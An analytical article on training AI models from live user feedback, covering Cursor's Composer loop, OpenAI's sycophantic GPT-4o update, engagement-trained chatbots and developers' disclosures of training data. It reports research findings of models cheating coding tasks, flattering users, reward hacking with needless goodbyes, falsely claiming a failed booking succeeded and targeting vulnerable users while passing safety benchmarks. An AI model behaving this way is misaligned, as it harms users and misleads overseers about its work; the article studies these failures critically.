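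Developers can catch cheating in simulation the same way. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor gave the model tasks that required rebuilding a feature removed from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both tricks with monitoring tools that use AI agents. In simulation, a developer can also rerun the session and inspect every file, which is often impossible on a customer's computer.

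Feedback from live users is least useful for correcting faults they can't see. Suppose careless code looks right to users 90% of the time, but 30% of the code that looks right has a hidden flaw, while careful code looks right 85% of the time and has no hidden flaws. If users spot a share $d$ of the flaws within the hour, before the system assigns the reward, they keep $0.9 \times (1 - 0.3d)$ of the careless code. This is below 85% only if $d$ is above about 19%. If $d$ is lower, the live loop trains Composer to be careless, and every measure in Cursor's A/B test could improve as this happens. Flattery in a chatbot raises a similar difficulty, because the users who could report it may enjoy it.

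### Longer tasks and later versions

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks in the background and return to the user only every few hours. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge finished work. The longer wait for feedback would also slow the loop. If a task takes four hours and the user reviews it two hours later, the reaction arrives six hours after the agent began, and a five-hour loop would already have replaced the checkpoint. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was shortening the cycle while it tuned the method but would have to lengthen it again for longer tasks.

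Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. Live data suits this well because it comes from the people the model is meant for, but a single organisation produces much less of it. A company with 500 programmers who each have 20 conversations a day would need about six working weeks to collect the 294,000 conversations in the earlier example.

Less has been published about the loop after Composer 1.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes further training on code followed by reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. It doesn't mention live training, even though Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, presents it as covering the full training process. But in the interview, recorded a couple of weeks after Composer 2's launch, Cassano described live training as ongoing, with Cursor updating the model from users' reactions and shipping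 a new version every few hours. Most likely, the report covers the model up to its release, and live training was applied to that released model.

Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 credits harder simulated tasks, 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, and the hints for individual errors. It does not mention the live loop, and neither does the outside summary *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor may have continued the loop without comment or paused it.

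Improvements from live training may not carry over from one version of Composer to the next. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If it started from Moonshot's weights each time, as the outside summary indicates, it lost the adjustments made to the previous version in response to users' reactions, though it could still reuse the recorded sessions or the improved reward formula. A new release also brought a large gain on CursorBench, where Composer 1.5 solved 44.2% of tasks and Composer 2 solved 61.3%. These scores aren't directly comparable with changes of 2% or 3% in users' behaviour, but they are consistent with Dzhulgakov's description of live training as a finishing touch.

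The product has since changed owners. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 30 November that Cursor was now called Grok Build and had kept its agent harness, the software that connects a model to the editor and its tools. In November the models menu on the company's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but not Composer. Users' reactions reach the developer through the harness, so the company could still run a live training loop on a Grok model, but it does not appear to have said whether it does.

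## Approval and engagement as rewards in chat

A thumbs-up in chat shows that a reply pleased the user, which is only sometimes the same as helping them. A programmer who accepts bad code often finds out when the program fails, but someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to walk out on a friend may prefer an answer that takes their side, and may never learn if the answer was bad.

Code also gives developers evidence that doesn't depend on ratings. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent Cloud trained a completion model on the code that programmers finally left in place, whatever the model had first suggested, and the accept rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The method relies on programmers correcting what is wrong because they are responsible for the result, but a conversation about a quarrel leaves no corrected version to train on.

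*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes a live experiment on how people respond to a chatbot that flatters them or takes their side. Sycophantic replies raised participants' ratings of response quality by 0.38 points and their stated likelihood of returning by 0.51. The replies also raised participants' conviction that they were in the right by 1.06 points and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by 0.51. A developer who rewarded high ratings or return visits would have trained this chatbot to flatter.

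Training can turn a mild preference of this kind into a strong habit. Suppose 30% of a model's replies agree with a user's mistaken belief, and users approve of 80% of the agreeing replies and 60% of the corrections. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. Under the standard penalty, the best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes. With approval rates as rewards, the odds of agreeing are multiplied by

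$$e^{\beta(0.8-0.6)} = e^{0.2\beta}$$

The model agrees 54% of the time at $\beta = 5$ and 76% at $\beta = 10$, although users approved of most corrections. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the initial direction of this drift depends on whether agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than other replies. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing replies. A penalty of 0.2 would stop the drift in the example, but the developer would need a reliable way to recognise when a reply endorses a mistake.

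### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two post-mortems. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, dated 2 May 2025, described the training and tests more fully.

OpenAI trains each update with several reward signals, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. For this update it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The first post-mortem implies that such ratings already played some part in training before OpenAI added this reward. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory.

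According to the second post-mortem, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes the combination weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and says user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made the effects worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Two changes that are harmless separately can together make training favour flattery, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.2 above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply 0.3 higher. If user ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the honest reply still leads by 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.05. Now suppose a separate change to the training halves the primary reward's margin to 0.1. The honest reply would still lead without user ratings,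 but with them its margin is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = −0.02, so training favours flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no results from versions that left out one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

The update's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided that the positive results from users outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

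OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. But The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour warned that the candidate, known internally as "HH", was too sycophantic. It also reports that HH had won the A/B tests because users came back more often.

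OpenAI's A/B tests were a poor check on this fault. They measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between paired answers, and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that includes them, even if its answers haven't improved.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

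OpenAI then changed its release process so that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Under the new rules, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update.

### Longer conversations and more hearts

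Developers of social chatbots have used engagement as a reward more openly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system at Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies, and a smaller model chose the one it predicted would engage the user most. Choosing among drafts this way can greatly change a chatbot's behaviour. If the chatbot writes a certain kind of reply 10% of the time, at least one of four drafts will be of that kind about 34% of the time, so a selector that always picks that kind when it appears more than triples its frequency.

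The researchers trained selectors on different signals and compared them with the plain chatbot for 30 days, using separate groups of at least 10,000 new users.

| What the selector predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
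| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The selector that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so even two measures of engagement can rank chatbots differently. The paper's summary reports a 70% gain in conversation length alongside a retention gain of more than 30%, but in this test the selector with the 30.3% retention gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the top rating of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a selector trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. A selector trained to predict three stars or more increased conversation length by about 10%. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking the best ones. They did not measure whether longer conversations or return visits were good for the users.

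Two years later, Meta trained a chatbot's weights on a similar signal. Users of its Meta AI assistant can put a heart on a reply, called a "love" reaction, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million examples to predict these reactions. They used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety based on expert annotators' judgements. An A/B test then compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much the predicted love reactions counted towards the reward. Each answered at least a million prompts.

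| Version | Weight on love | Love reactions per million replies | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | (reference) | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The model's goodbyes were reward hacking. Users often leave a heart when they are about to end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained more aggressively for hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still chatting. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

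The predictor was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes scored justified refusals too low because users seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped with the refusals, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract the low scores.

Han and colleagues chose love reactions (hearts) partly because they correlate with retention. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% better odds of still being active in the second week. But the aggressive version raised the overall share by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, an increase that small would improve the odds of retention by about 0.02%. The gain in hearts is real but weak evidence that people found the assistant more worth returning to. The smaller gain of 9.7% is also less certain than its reported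 p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the calculation treats prompts from the same person as independent.

### Repeated releases at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta repeated such training to develop 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released the last eight to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. It compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic each. The tests measured how often people used the characters (breadth) and how much they used them when they did (depth).

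Seven of the eight public versions improved engagement. Version 14 was among the best, with gains of 8.8% in breadth and 11.2% in depth. Not all of this progress came from training on engagement, since letting the characters send pictures raised breadth by 1.7% in its own test. The social training also lowered the model's score on a hard mathematics test, which was 50.5% by version 7, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was built from.

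Version 12 was the exception, as breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Yet on user traffic, a reward model preferred its replies to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. On conversations from internal testers, it preferred them only 43.7% of the time. Training had steered version 12 towards replies that the reward model overrated. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two percentages as a warning, and aim to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%.

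Meta's researchers also decided against using predicted user reactions directly as reinforcement learning rewards. Users often gave a thumbs-up to a final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the predictor favoured wordy answers over questions. (Composer had the opposite incentive, since asking a question let it avoid a risky edit.) Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. And because some uses, such as romantic role-play, attract a different mix of ratings from others, a predictor could predict ratings well from the topic alone, regardless of the reply's quality. Meta therefore based its main reward on trained annotators' comparisons of replies, many of which responded to real users' messages. It used predicted user reactions only to help select examples for an earlier stage of training.

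Engagement is also used as a target in mental health. *SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI adjusts the system prompt of Ash, its support chatbot, to increase the share of users who return the next day. Clinicians review each candidate prompt, and a candidate that does worse on safety or sycophancy tests cannot be chosen. The paper defends this target because people who use Ash more tend to improve more on a depression questionnaire, and because questionnaires are hard to administer at scale. But people may keep using Ash because they feel it is helping, so the correlation doesn't show that a prompt that brings more people back will relieve more depression.

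### Would a faster loop have helped?

None of these systems meets all three conditions for live online RL.

| System | Did training change the chatbot's weights? | Did the signal come from real users? | Did users of each version supply the next round within about a day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai's selector | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes | Partly | No, major updates came about two months apart |
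| Meta AI with love reactions | Yes | Partly | No, this was a single comparison, and each training run took one to two days |
| Meta's social characters | Yes | Partly, with annotators as the main source | No, versions came about a month apart |
| Ash | No, only the prompt | Yes | Not as described, and next-day return takes a day to measure |

A faster loop would probably have helped with failures like version 12, where the reward model mispredicted what users would do. Reward models go out of date quickly. In Meta's project, a reward model trained on comparisons up to 23 September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in the next batch of live chats, from October, 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. A model also trained on the October batch reached 64.4%. In another test, Nie and colleagues trained the same checkpoint on either recent user messages or messages sent to older versions.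 Training on the recent messages produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

The love-trained assistant failed in a different way. Its reward model correctly predicted that the new replies would earn more hearts, but hearts were a poor measure of helpfulness. Collecting hearts every two hours would make the predictions more accurate, but the signal would be just as misleading. If GPT-4o had been trained this way, the approval that got the update through its A/B test would have become the reward for further changes in the same direction. Users would also have received the change in many small steps, rather than in one release they could compare with the previous day's version, which might have made the flattery harder to notice.

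### Targeting the users who reward harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated such a loop with users who sometimes reward harmful replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round they trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then used the new version to collect more.

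In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to react badly when told of an error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged it. The model learned to give this encouragement within a few rounds, despite its safety training.

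Most real people would presumably not reward such encouragement, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Each user's background contained hints about whether they were gameable, such as being gullible or independent. The trained model encouraged the harmful wishes of the gameable users and gave the others appropriate advice.

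This follows from the policy-gradient formula, because what a user has said is part of the situation. Suppose approval counts as +1 and disapproval as −1, and that the 2% approve only of encouragement while everyone else approves only of good advice. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. Giving everyone encouragement earns −0.96, so a model that couldn't tell users apart would never learn to do it. A model that can tell them apart earns 1.0 by giving each group what it approves of. That is only 0.04 more than giving everyone good advice, and 98% of users see no change, so an A/B test of average satisfaction would show at most a slight improvement.

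Mixing standard safety examples into the therapy training, up to 75% of the data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which would have made the model look safer than it was. Even without that mixing, models trained to please gameable users often scored no worse than the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of users were gameable, the difference from the original model's scores disappeared.

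They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but some borderline conversations passed the filter, and the therapy model could still learn from them to encourage users. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The filter had more trouble recognising this as harmful.

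Williams and colleagues show that if some users reward harm and their messages reveal this, ordinary training can teach a chatbot to identify and exploit them. Simulations can't establish how many real users reward harm or how clearly their messages would identify them. The researchers wrote the rules by which simulated users gave approval, and they describe as unrealistic one of their four settings, in which users enjoy a harmful action and then rate the chatbot more highly. Real users may also complain, or quit once the advice has hurt them, but some may reward harmful replies on purpose, as the attackers did in Hillel and colleagues' poisoning tests.

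El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, later found a similar trade-off without a vulnerable minority when they trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. A large percentage rise can start from a small base, and these audiences were also artificial. The production evidence from OpenAI and Meta is about flattery and needless goodbyes, and includes no documented case of a chatbot learning from live feedback to single out vulnerable people.

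### Better signals

A developer could reply that these are failures of particular signals, and that users would give better feedback if asked at a better time. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *RLHS*. They trained two versions of a shopping assistant on ratings from a language model that played the customer. For one version, the simulated customer rated the conversation right after deciding what to buy, while for the other it first learned whether the product met its requirements.

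The researchers then tested both assistants on 200 people, who had to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Right after deciding, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Regret was 64% with the first and 23% with the second. An A/B test that collected only immediate ratings would not have shown this difference.

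The delay helped because the buyers had learned something by then. Next-day return is also a delayed signal, but a user who leaves convinced that a quarrel was all the other person's fault may return the next day for more reassurance. In the sycophancy experiment, flattery increased people's stated wish to return, and HH reportedly won its A/B tests on return visits. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would therefore help only if users find out whether the advice was good before they report their satisfaction.

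As with Composer's longer tasks, waiting for real outcomes conflicts with fast training. In a loop like Tab's, a rating that arrives after 30 days refers to a checkpoint about 360 versions old. Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by simulating the outcome, but then the training signal no longer comes from real users. Simulation is also easier when the facts can be looked up, such as a product's features, than when they can't, such as what will happen if a particular person leaves a marriage.

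Task outcomes work best as rewards where the user has to produce something that can be checked, as in Echo. Some chats also involve this, such as a request for a spreadsheet formula. But Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where there is usually no finished product to check.

Combining several rewards has a mixed record. In Meta's test, a small weight on love brought a modest gain in hearts and a 4% loss in helpfulness, and a larger weight made the tradeoff much worse. OpenAI added a reward to the several it already used, and it believes the changes weakened the one that mattered most for preventing sycophancy. In a weighted sum, enough approval can make up for any loss elsewhere. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding love only when the helpfulness score is high, but had not tested this. They expect it would allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation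 but not in the middle. Extra hearts can't outweigh a minimum helpfulness score, but the minimum only works if the scorer recognises the fault, and the filter in the booking experiment often did not.

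## What frontier developers do with user data

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI all reserve the right to train on what consumers type into their chatbots. Their public documents don't describe a general-purpose model whose weights change within hours of its users' responses. But the documents don't rule out live online RL, because in them the developers are vague about when they update their models and rarely disclose whether they used people's reactions as rewards. SpaceXAI writes that one of its models keeps changing after release but doesn't explain how.

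### Permission to train

Companies may usually train on consumers' chats unless the consumers object. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company may use individuals' interactions with products such as ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, subject to their settings and opt-outs. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives similar terms for Grok.

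In 2025, Anthropic began training on users' chats unless they opted out. According to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, it had previously trained only on the chats of users who opted in. If 5% of users would opt in and 20% would opt out, the switch gives the company 16 times as many chats. Anthropic may also process chats from people who have opted out if the content triggers a safety review or the user reports it through a feedback button.

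Google (2026) tells Gemini users that, depending on their settings, it uses their data to improve its services, including the Gemini models. This applies even to recordings that start by accident, such as when a phone mistakes a noise for "Hey Google". In October, Google's list of the data Gemini collects included screen captures from a remote browser and the names of smart home devices (Google, 2026), though Google does not necessarily train on everything it collects.

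Business customers get different terms. Google (2026) promises companies, schools and public bodies that use Workspace, its office software, that it won't train generative models on their content outside their own domain without permission. Anthropic has separate rules for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, through which other companies' software calls the model, but it treats a programmer who uses Claude Code on a personal plan as a consumer. OpenAI's statement about GPT-6 Astra covers only individuals, and SpaceXAI's summary doesn't distinguish between individuals and businesses.

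None of these permissions specifies when a company may train on a chat, so it could do so within an hour or a year later.

Developers can also train on a conversation without using the user's response to the model, which live online RL needs for its reward. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) from xAI, now called SpaceXAI, describes two uses of production data that don't need this response. xAI used a mix of production and synthetic data to train the model to refuse harmful requests. It also built a test for flattery by adding opposite beliefs to real conversations, such as a question about UFO sightings.

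xAI's privacy policy, which Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* quotes, allows the company to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to develop and improve its service. The Stanford researchers still gave xAI a zero on disclosure of the usage data behind its models, because a general permission doesn't identify what the company used.

### The EU's question about continuous training

The European Union's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of the training data. In its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the European Commission asks for the date of the newest data and whether the model is "continuously trained on new or dynamic data after this date". The summary has to cover every stage of training and any user input the model actively learns from while running, so it has to include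 live online reinforcement learning from users.

OpenAI says the newest data for GPT-6 Astra dates from 6 August 2026, four weeks before release, but does not answer the rest of the question. Four weeks is about 134 cycles of Composer's five-hour loop. AIAL, an academic group that grades these summaries, noted the same omission for an earlier OpenAI model in *GPT-5.5* (2026) and rated it a minor fault.

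OpenAI also answered "no" to training on interactions with Astra itself and "yes" to training on interactions with its other products. It dated the summary the day before release, when Astra had no public users to learn from, so the "no" does not by itself rule out live training after release. OpenAI applies the summary's disclosures to later releases of the model as well, which would extend the "no" to them. But it lists ChatGPT among its other products, so it could report people's reactions to Astra in ChatGPT under the "yes".

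OpenAI's models change after launch. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI warns that its scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from the scores at launch. But separate training runs can also produce new versions without live online learning, as they did for GPT-4o.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, from the first model in November 2025 to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff but says it "may periodically update models after this date". "Periodically" suggests separate updates, though they could come at any interval. Google says it trains AI models on chats with Gemini Apps, and that the data for the later stages of training included human preferences. It doesn't say whether those preferences came from users or paid raters.

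SpaceXAI comes closest to claiming a live loop. It writes that the data for Grok 4.5 and its successor, Grok 4.6, dates from no later than June 2026, and that the model "is also continuously refined on new data after this date". This amounts to a yes to the Commission's question, but the company doesn't identify the new data, which could be licensed text or synthetic problems, or say how often it refines the model.

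The dates also suggest that the sentence doesn't describe live training. It appeared in xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July, the day Grok 4.5 came out, so it could only have described a plan or work on the model before release. Five weeks later SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6, developed from a Grok 4.5 checkpoint, and still gave June as the latest date for the data. If Grok 4.5 had been learning from its users throughout July and Grok 4.6 had inherited the result, a later date would be more natural. SpaceXAI could still be counting that learning under the "refined" clause, so the dates make a live loop less likely but don't rule it out.

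On 8 July, xAI answered yes when asked whether it had trained Grok 4.5 on interactions with the model. The public had barely begun to use Grok 4.5 by then, and its training data stopped in June, so those interactions must have been with earlier versions of Grok or with testers. OpenAI answered no, yet both companies could be describing the same practice of training a new model on conversations with its predecessors.

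The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so better answers may come. But the template is designed to let companies keep the details of their training methods secret. It also excludes customer data that a developer uses to adapt a model for a specific purpose, so the organisation-specific versions of Composer that Cursor was exploring might never appear in a summary. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that keeps training its model must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes it materially. A five-hour training loop would go through nearly 900 checkpoints in six months.

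### The Grok models trained with Cursor

The Grok models are the best test of whether a frontier developer would choose live training, because Cursor, which published Composer's live loop, helped build them. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor in August was worth $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Cursor's product has been renamed Grok Build, a name it shares with SpaceXAI's own coding agent. When Grok 4.5 came out in July, Cursor was still a "soon-to-be subsidiary", as Peers put it in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*.

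Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says Cursor contributed trillions of tokens to the training data. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) says the company used anonymised "workflow data" from Cursor in supplemental training, a stage between the initial training on general text and the final tuning.

In a stage like this, a model usually learns to predict the next token of the recorded text. A 50,000-token session gives it 50,000 predictions to learn from, while a live loop might get only a few rewards from the same session. But the model also learns to predict bad work, unless the developer filters the logs or corrects the resulting habits later.

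Cursor discovered that Grok 4.5's training data had accidentally included an old snapshot of Cursor's code. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, so Cursor left that benchmark out of the announcement. A similar leak in Composer's live loop would make one of Composer's release tests less reliable when the developer has the least time to notice.

The reinforcement learning for Grok 4.5 took place in constructed environments. An engineer specified a problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of AI agents then built, tested and refined the environment around it. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Cursor needed problems that even frontier models fail at, because a model stops learning from tasks it has mastered.

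The policy-gradient formula shows why. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, subtract the average as a baseline, and let $p$ be the success rate. The rewards then have a variance of

$$p(1-p)$$

which is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves 99% of the time. On the easier task, nearly every attempt earns the average reward and so hardly moves the weights. Engineers can design tasks near the 50% mark, whereas users send whatever they need that day. This may be one reason Cursor did not make its users' reactions the centre of Grok's training, though the company hasn't said so.

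Grok 4.6 followed the same pattern. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* give nearly identical accounts. Grok 4.5 generated worked examples in science, software and office work, and other models screened out the faulty ones. Grok 4.6 was trained on the rest and then in simulated environments for tasks such as web development and computer-aided design. Generating examples this way doesn't require user reactions to Grok 4.5.

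SpaceXAI's two documents of 12 August differ slightly on when Cursor's user data was used in training. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) places it in supplemental training, before reinforcement learning. The EU summary places it in "additional post-training and fine-tuning", which could include reinforcement learning. The card also mentions "human and synthetic reward signals". The human signals might come from Cursor's users or from paid experts. xAI had already used the same phrase in April for Grok 4.20, so it is not evidence that Cursor's users supplied rewards.

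Unless it notes otherwise, SpaceXAI reports results for the "final deployed checkpoint" of Grok 4.6. A model that changed every few hours would have no final checkpoint, so the phrase suggests that the company launched a fixed version, though it doesn't show that the version stayed fixed. SpaceXAI revised the card five days later and changed several scores, but it described those changes as corrections and updates to the tests and didn't mention a new model.

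Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a new, larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run, weighted towards problems that take many hours. It mentions no live training. Cursor says the separate model card documents benchmarks and safeguard tests. Any live adjustments to Grok 4.6 would probably have been lost when the base model changed, as with a new version of Composer.

Cursor may also have kept live training for its smaller models. In July it said it would continue to offer Composer 2.5 and release new models of that size. Live training for Composer and separate training runs for Grok would be consistent with everything the two companies had published by then.

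### The claim about weekly learning in Grok 4.20

The most likely counterexample is a February 2026 claim that Grok 4.20 would improve every week from use. If it meant that users' reactions changed the model's weights each week, Grok 4.20 had a learning loop much faster than batch retraining, though still slower than the one-day limit for live online RL. But "improve from use" could also mean that engineers read complaints and rewrote the system prompt, as they did for Grok 4 in July 2025, or fixed the tools around the model. Without details from Musk or xAI on what would change and how, the claim can't establish any of these.

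xAI's system card of 7 April would have been a natural place to describe such a loop. It describes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning on human and synthetic reward signals. It doesn't mention weekly learning. Like the later cards, it gives most results for the final deployed checkpoint. That could mean one fixed model or simply the latest in a series, so the card neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

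Users would find it hard to tell by observation whether a model is learning from them live. xAI notes in its consumer FAQ that Grok can search public posts on X, so it can discuss current news even if its weights haven't changed for months. Weekly releases wouldn't be proof either, because a company can train several versions in advance on old data and release one each week. Better evidence would be a dated series of checkpoints, with a statement of which users' responses went into each one and what rewards those responses produced.

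### How much silence proves

Cursor's own record shows why silence is weak evidence, since its technical report on Composer 2 left out the live loop that its research lead described soon afterwards. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer runs a live loop, and that a developer with a loop would mention it in a model card half the time. If the card doesn't mention one, the chance becomes

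$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8} \approx 0.11$$

so the card's silence roughly halves the probability. A second silent card from the same company adds less than the first, since the omission may just be company policy.

The case that frontier developers mostly avoid live online RL therefore rests mainly on their descriptions of separate training runs, constructed environments and dated releases. The table shows how much those descriptions cover.

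| Developer | User data it may use | Form of training described | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Individuals' use of ChatGPT, Codex and similar products, with opt-outs | A training run before release, then later versions of the model | Whether GPT-6 Astra trains continuously, and how much users' reactions count |
| Anthropic | Consumer chats unless the user opts out, with separate rules for commercial products | Model training in general, with no method given in the consumer terms | How soon chats affect a model, and whether reactions serve as rewards |
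| Google | Gemini Apps chats, depending on settings, but not Workspace content outside the customer's domain without permission | Instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and human preferences, with periodic updates | The interval between updates, and whose preferences it uses |
| SpaceXAI (Grok 4.20) | Production data, including in refusal training | Worked examples, then reinforcement learning on human and synthetic rewards | What, if anything, the model learned from users each week |
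| SpaceXAI and Cursor (Grok 4.5 and 4.6) | Grok chats with opt-outs, and anonymised Cursor workflow data | Supplemental training, worked examples, and reinforcement learning in constructed environments | What "continuously refined" means, and who supplies the human rewards |
| SpaceXAI and Cursor (Grok 4.7) | None named in Cursor's announcement | A larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run on tasks of many hours | Which user data went in, and whether training continued after release |

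## Whether user behaviour can train a general assistant

Users' reactions are a weaker guide for training a general assistant than for training a code editor, which may partly explain why frontier developers rely on separate training runs. A general assistant answers medical questions, drafts emails and carries out long tasks on a computer. The table compares a general assistant with Cursor's two products.

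| | Code completion | Coding agent | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before feedback | Seconds | Usually under an hour | Seconds for a reaction, but months for some results |
| Clarity of the outcome | The programmer accepts or doesn't | The user keeps the edit or complains, often without saying why | Often unclear, even to the user |
| Length of the action | A few lines | Up to 50 rounds or more | Anything from one sentence to hundreds of steps |
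| Comparable cases | Very many | Fewer, since projects differ | Few on most subjects |
| Ease of reversal | One keystroke | Restoring old files, unless a command changed something else | Often impossible once someone has followed advice or sent a message |

Training relies on averages, so it needs enough comparable cases. Suppose an assistant has 10 million conversations a day, one in 100,000 concerns a particular kind of visa, and one user in 20 reacts in a way the system can score. That gives five scored reactions a day, or about one per five-hour cycle. A batch collected over three months would contain about 450. Reactions on other subjects also change the weights, but they don't show what was wrong with the visa advice.

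Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* that search engines learn from detailed patterns of clicks, whereas chatbot users often leave without reacting, or react only to the answer as a whole.

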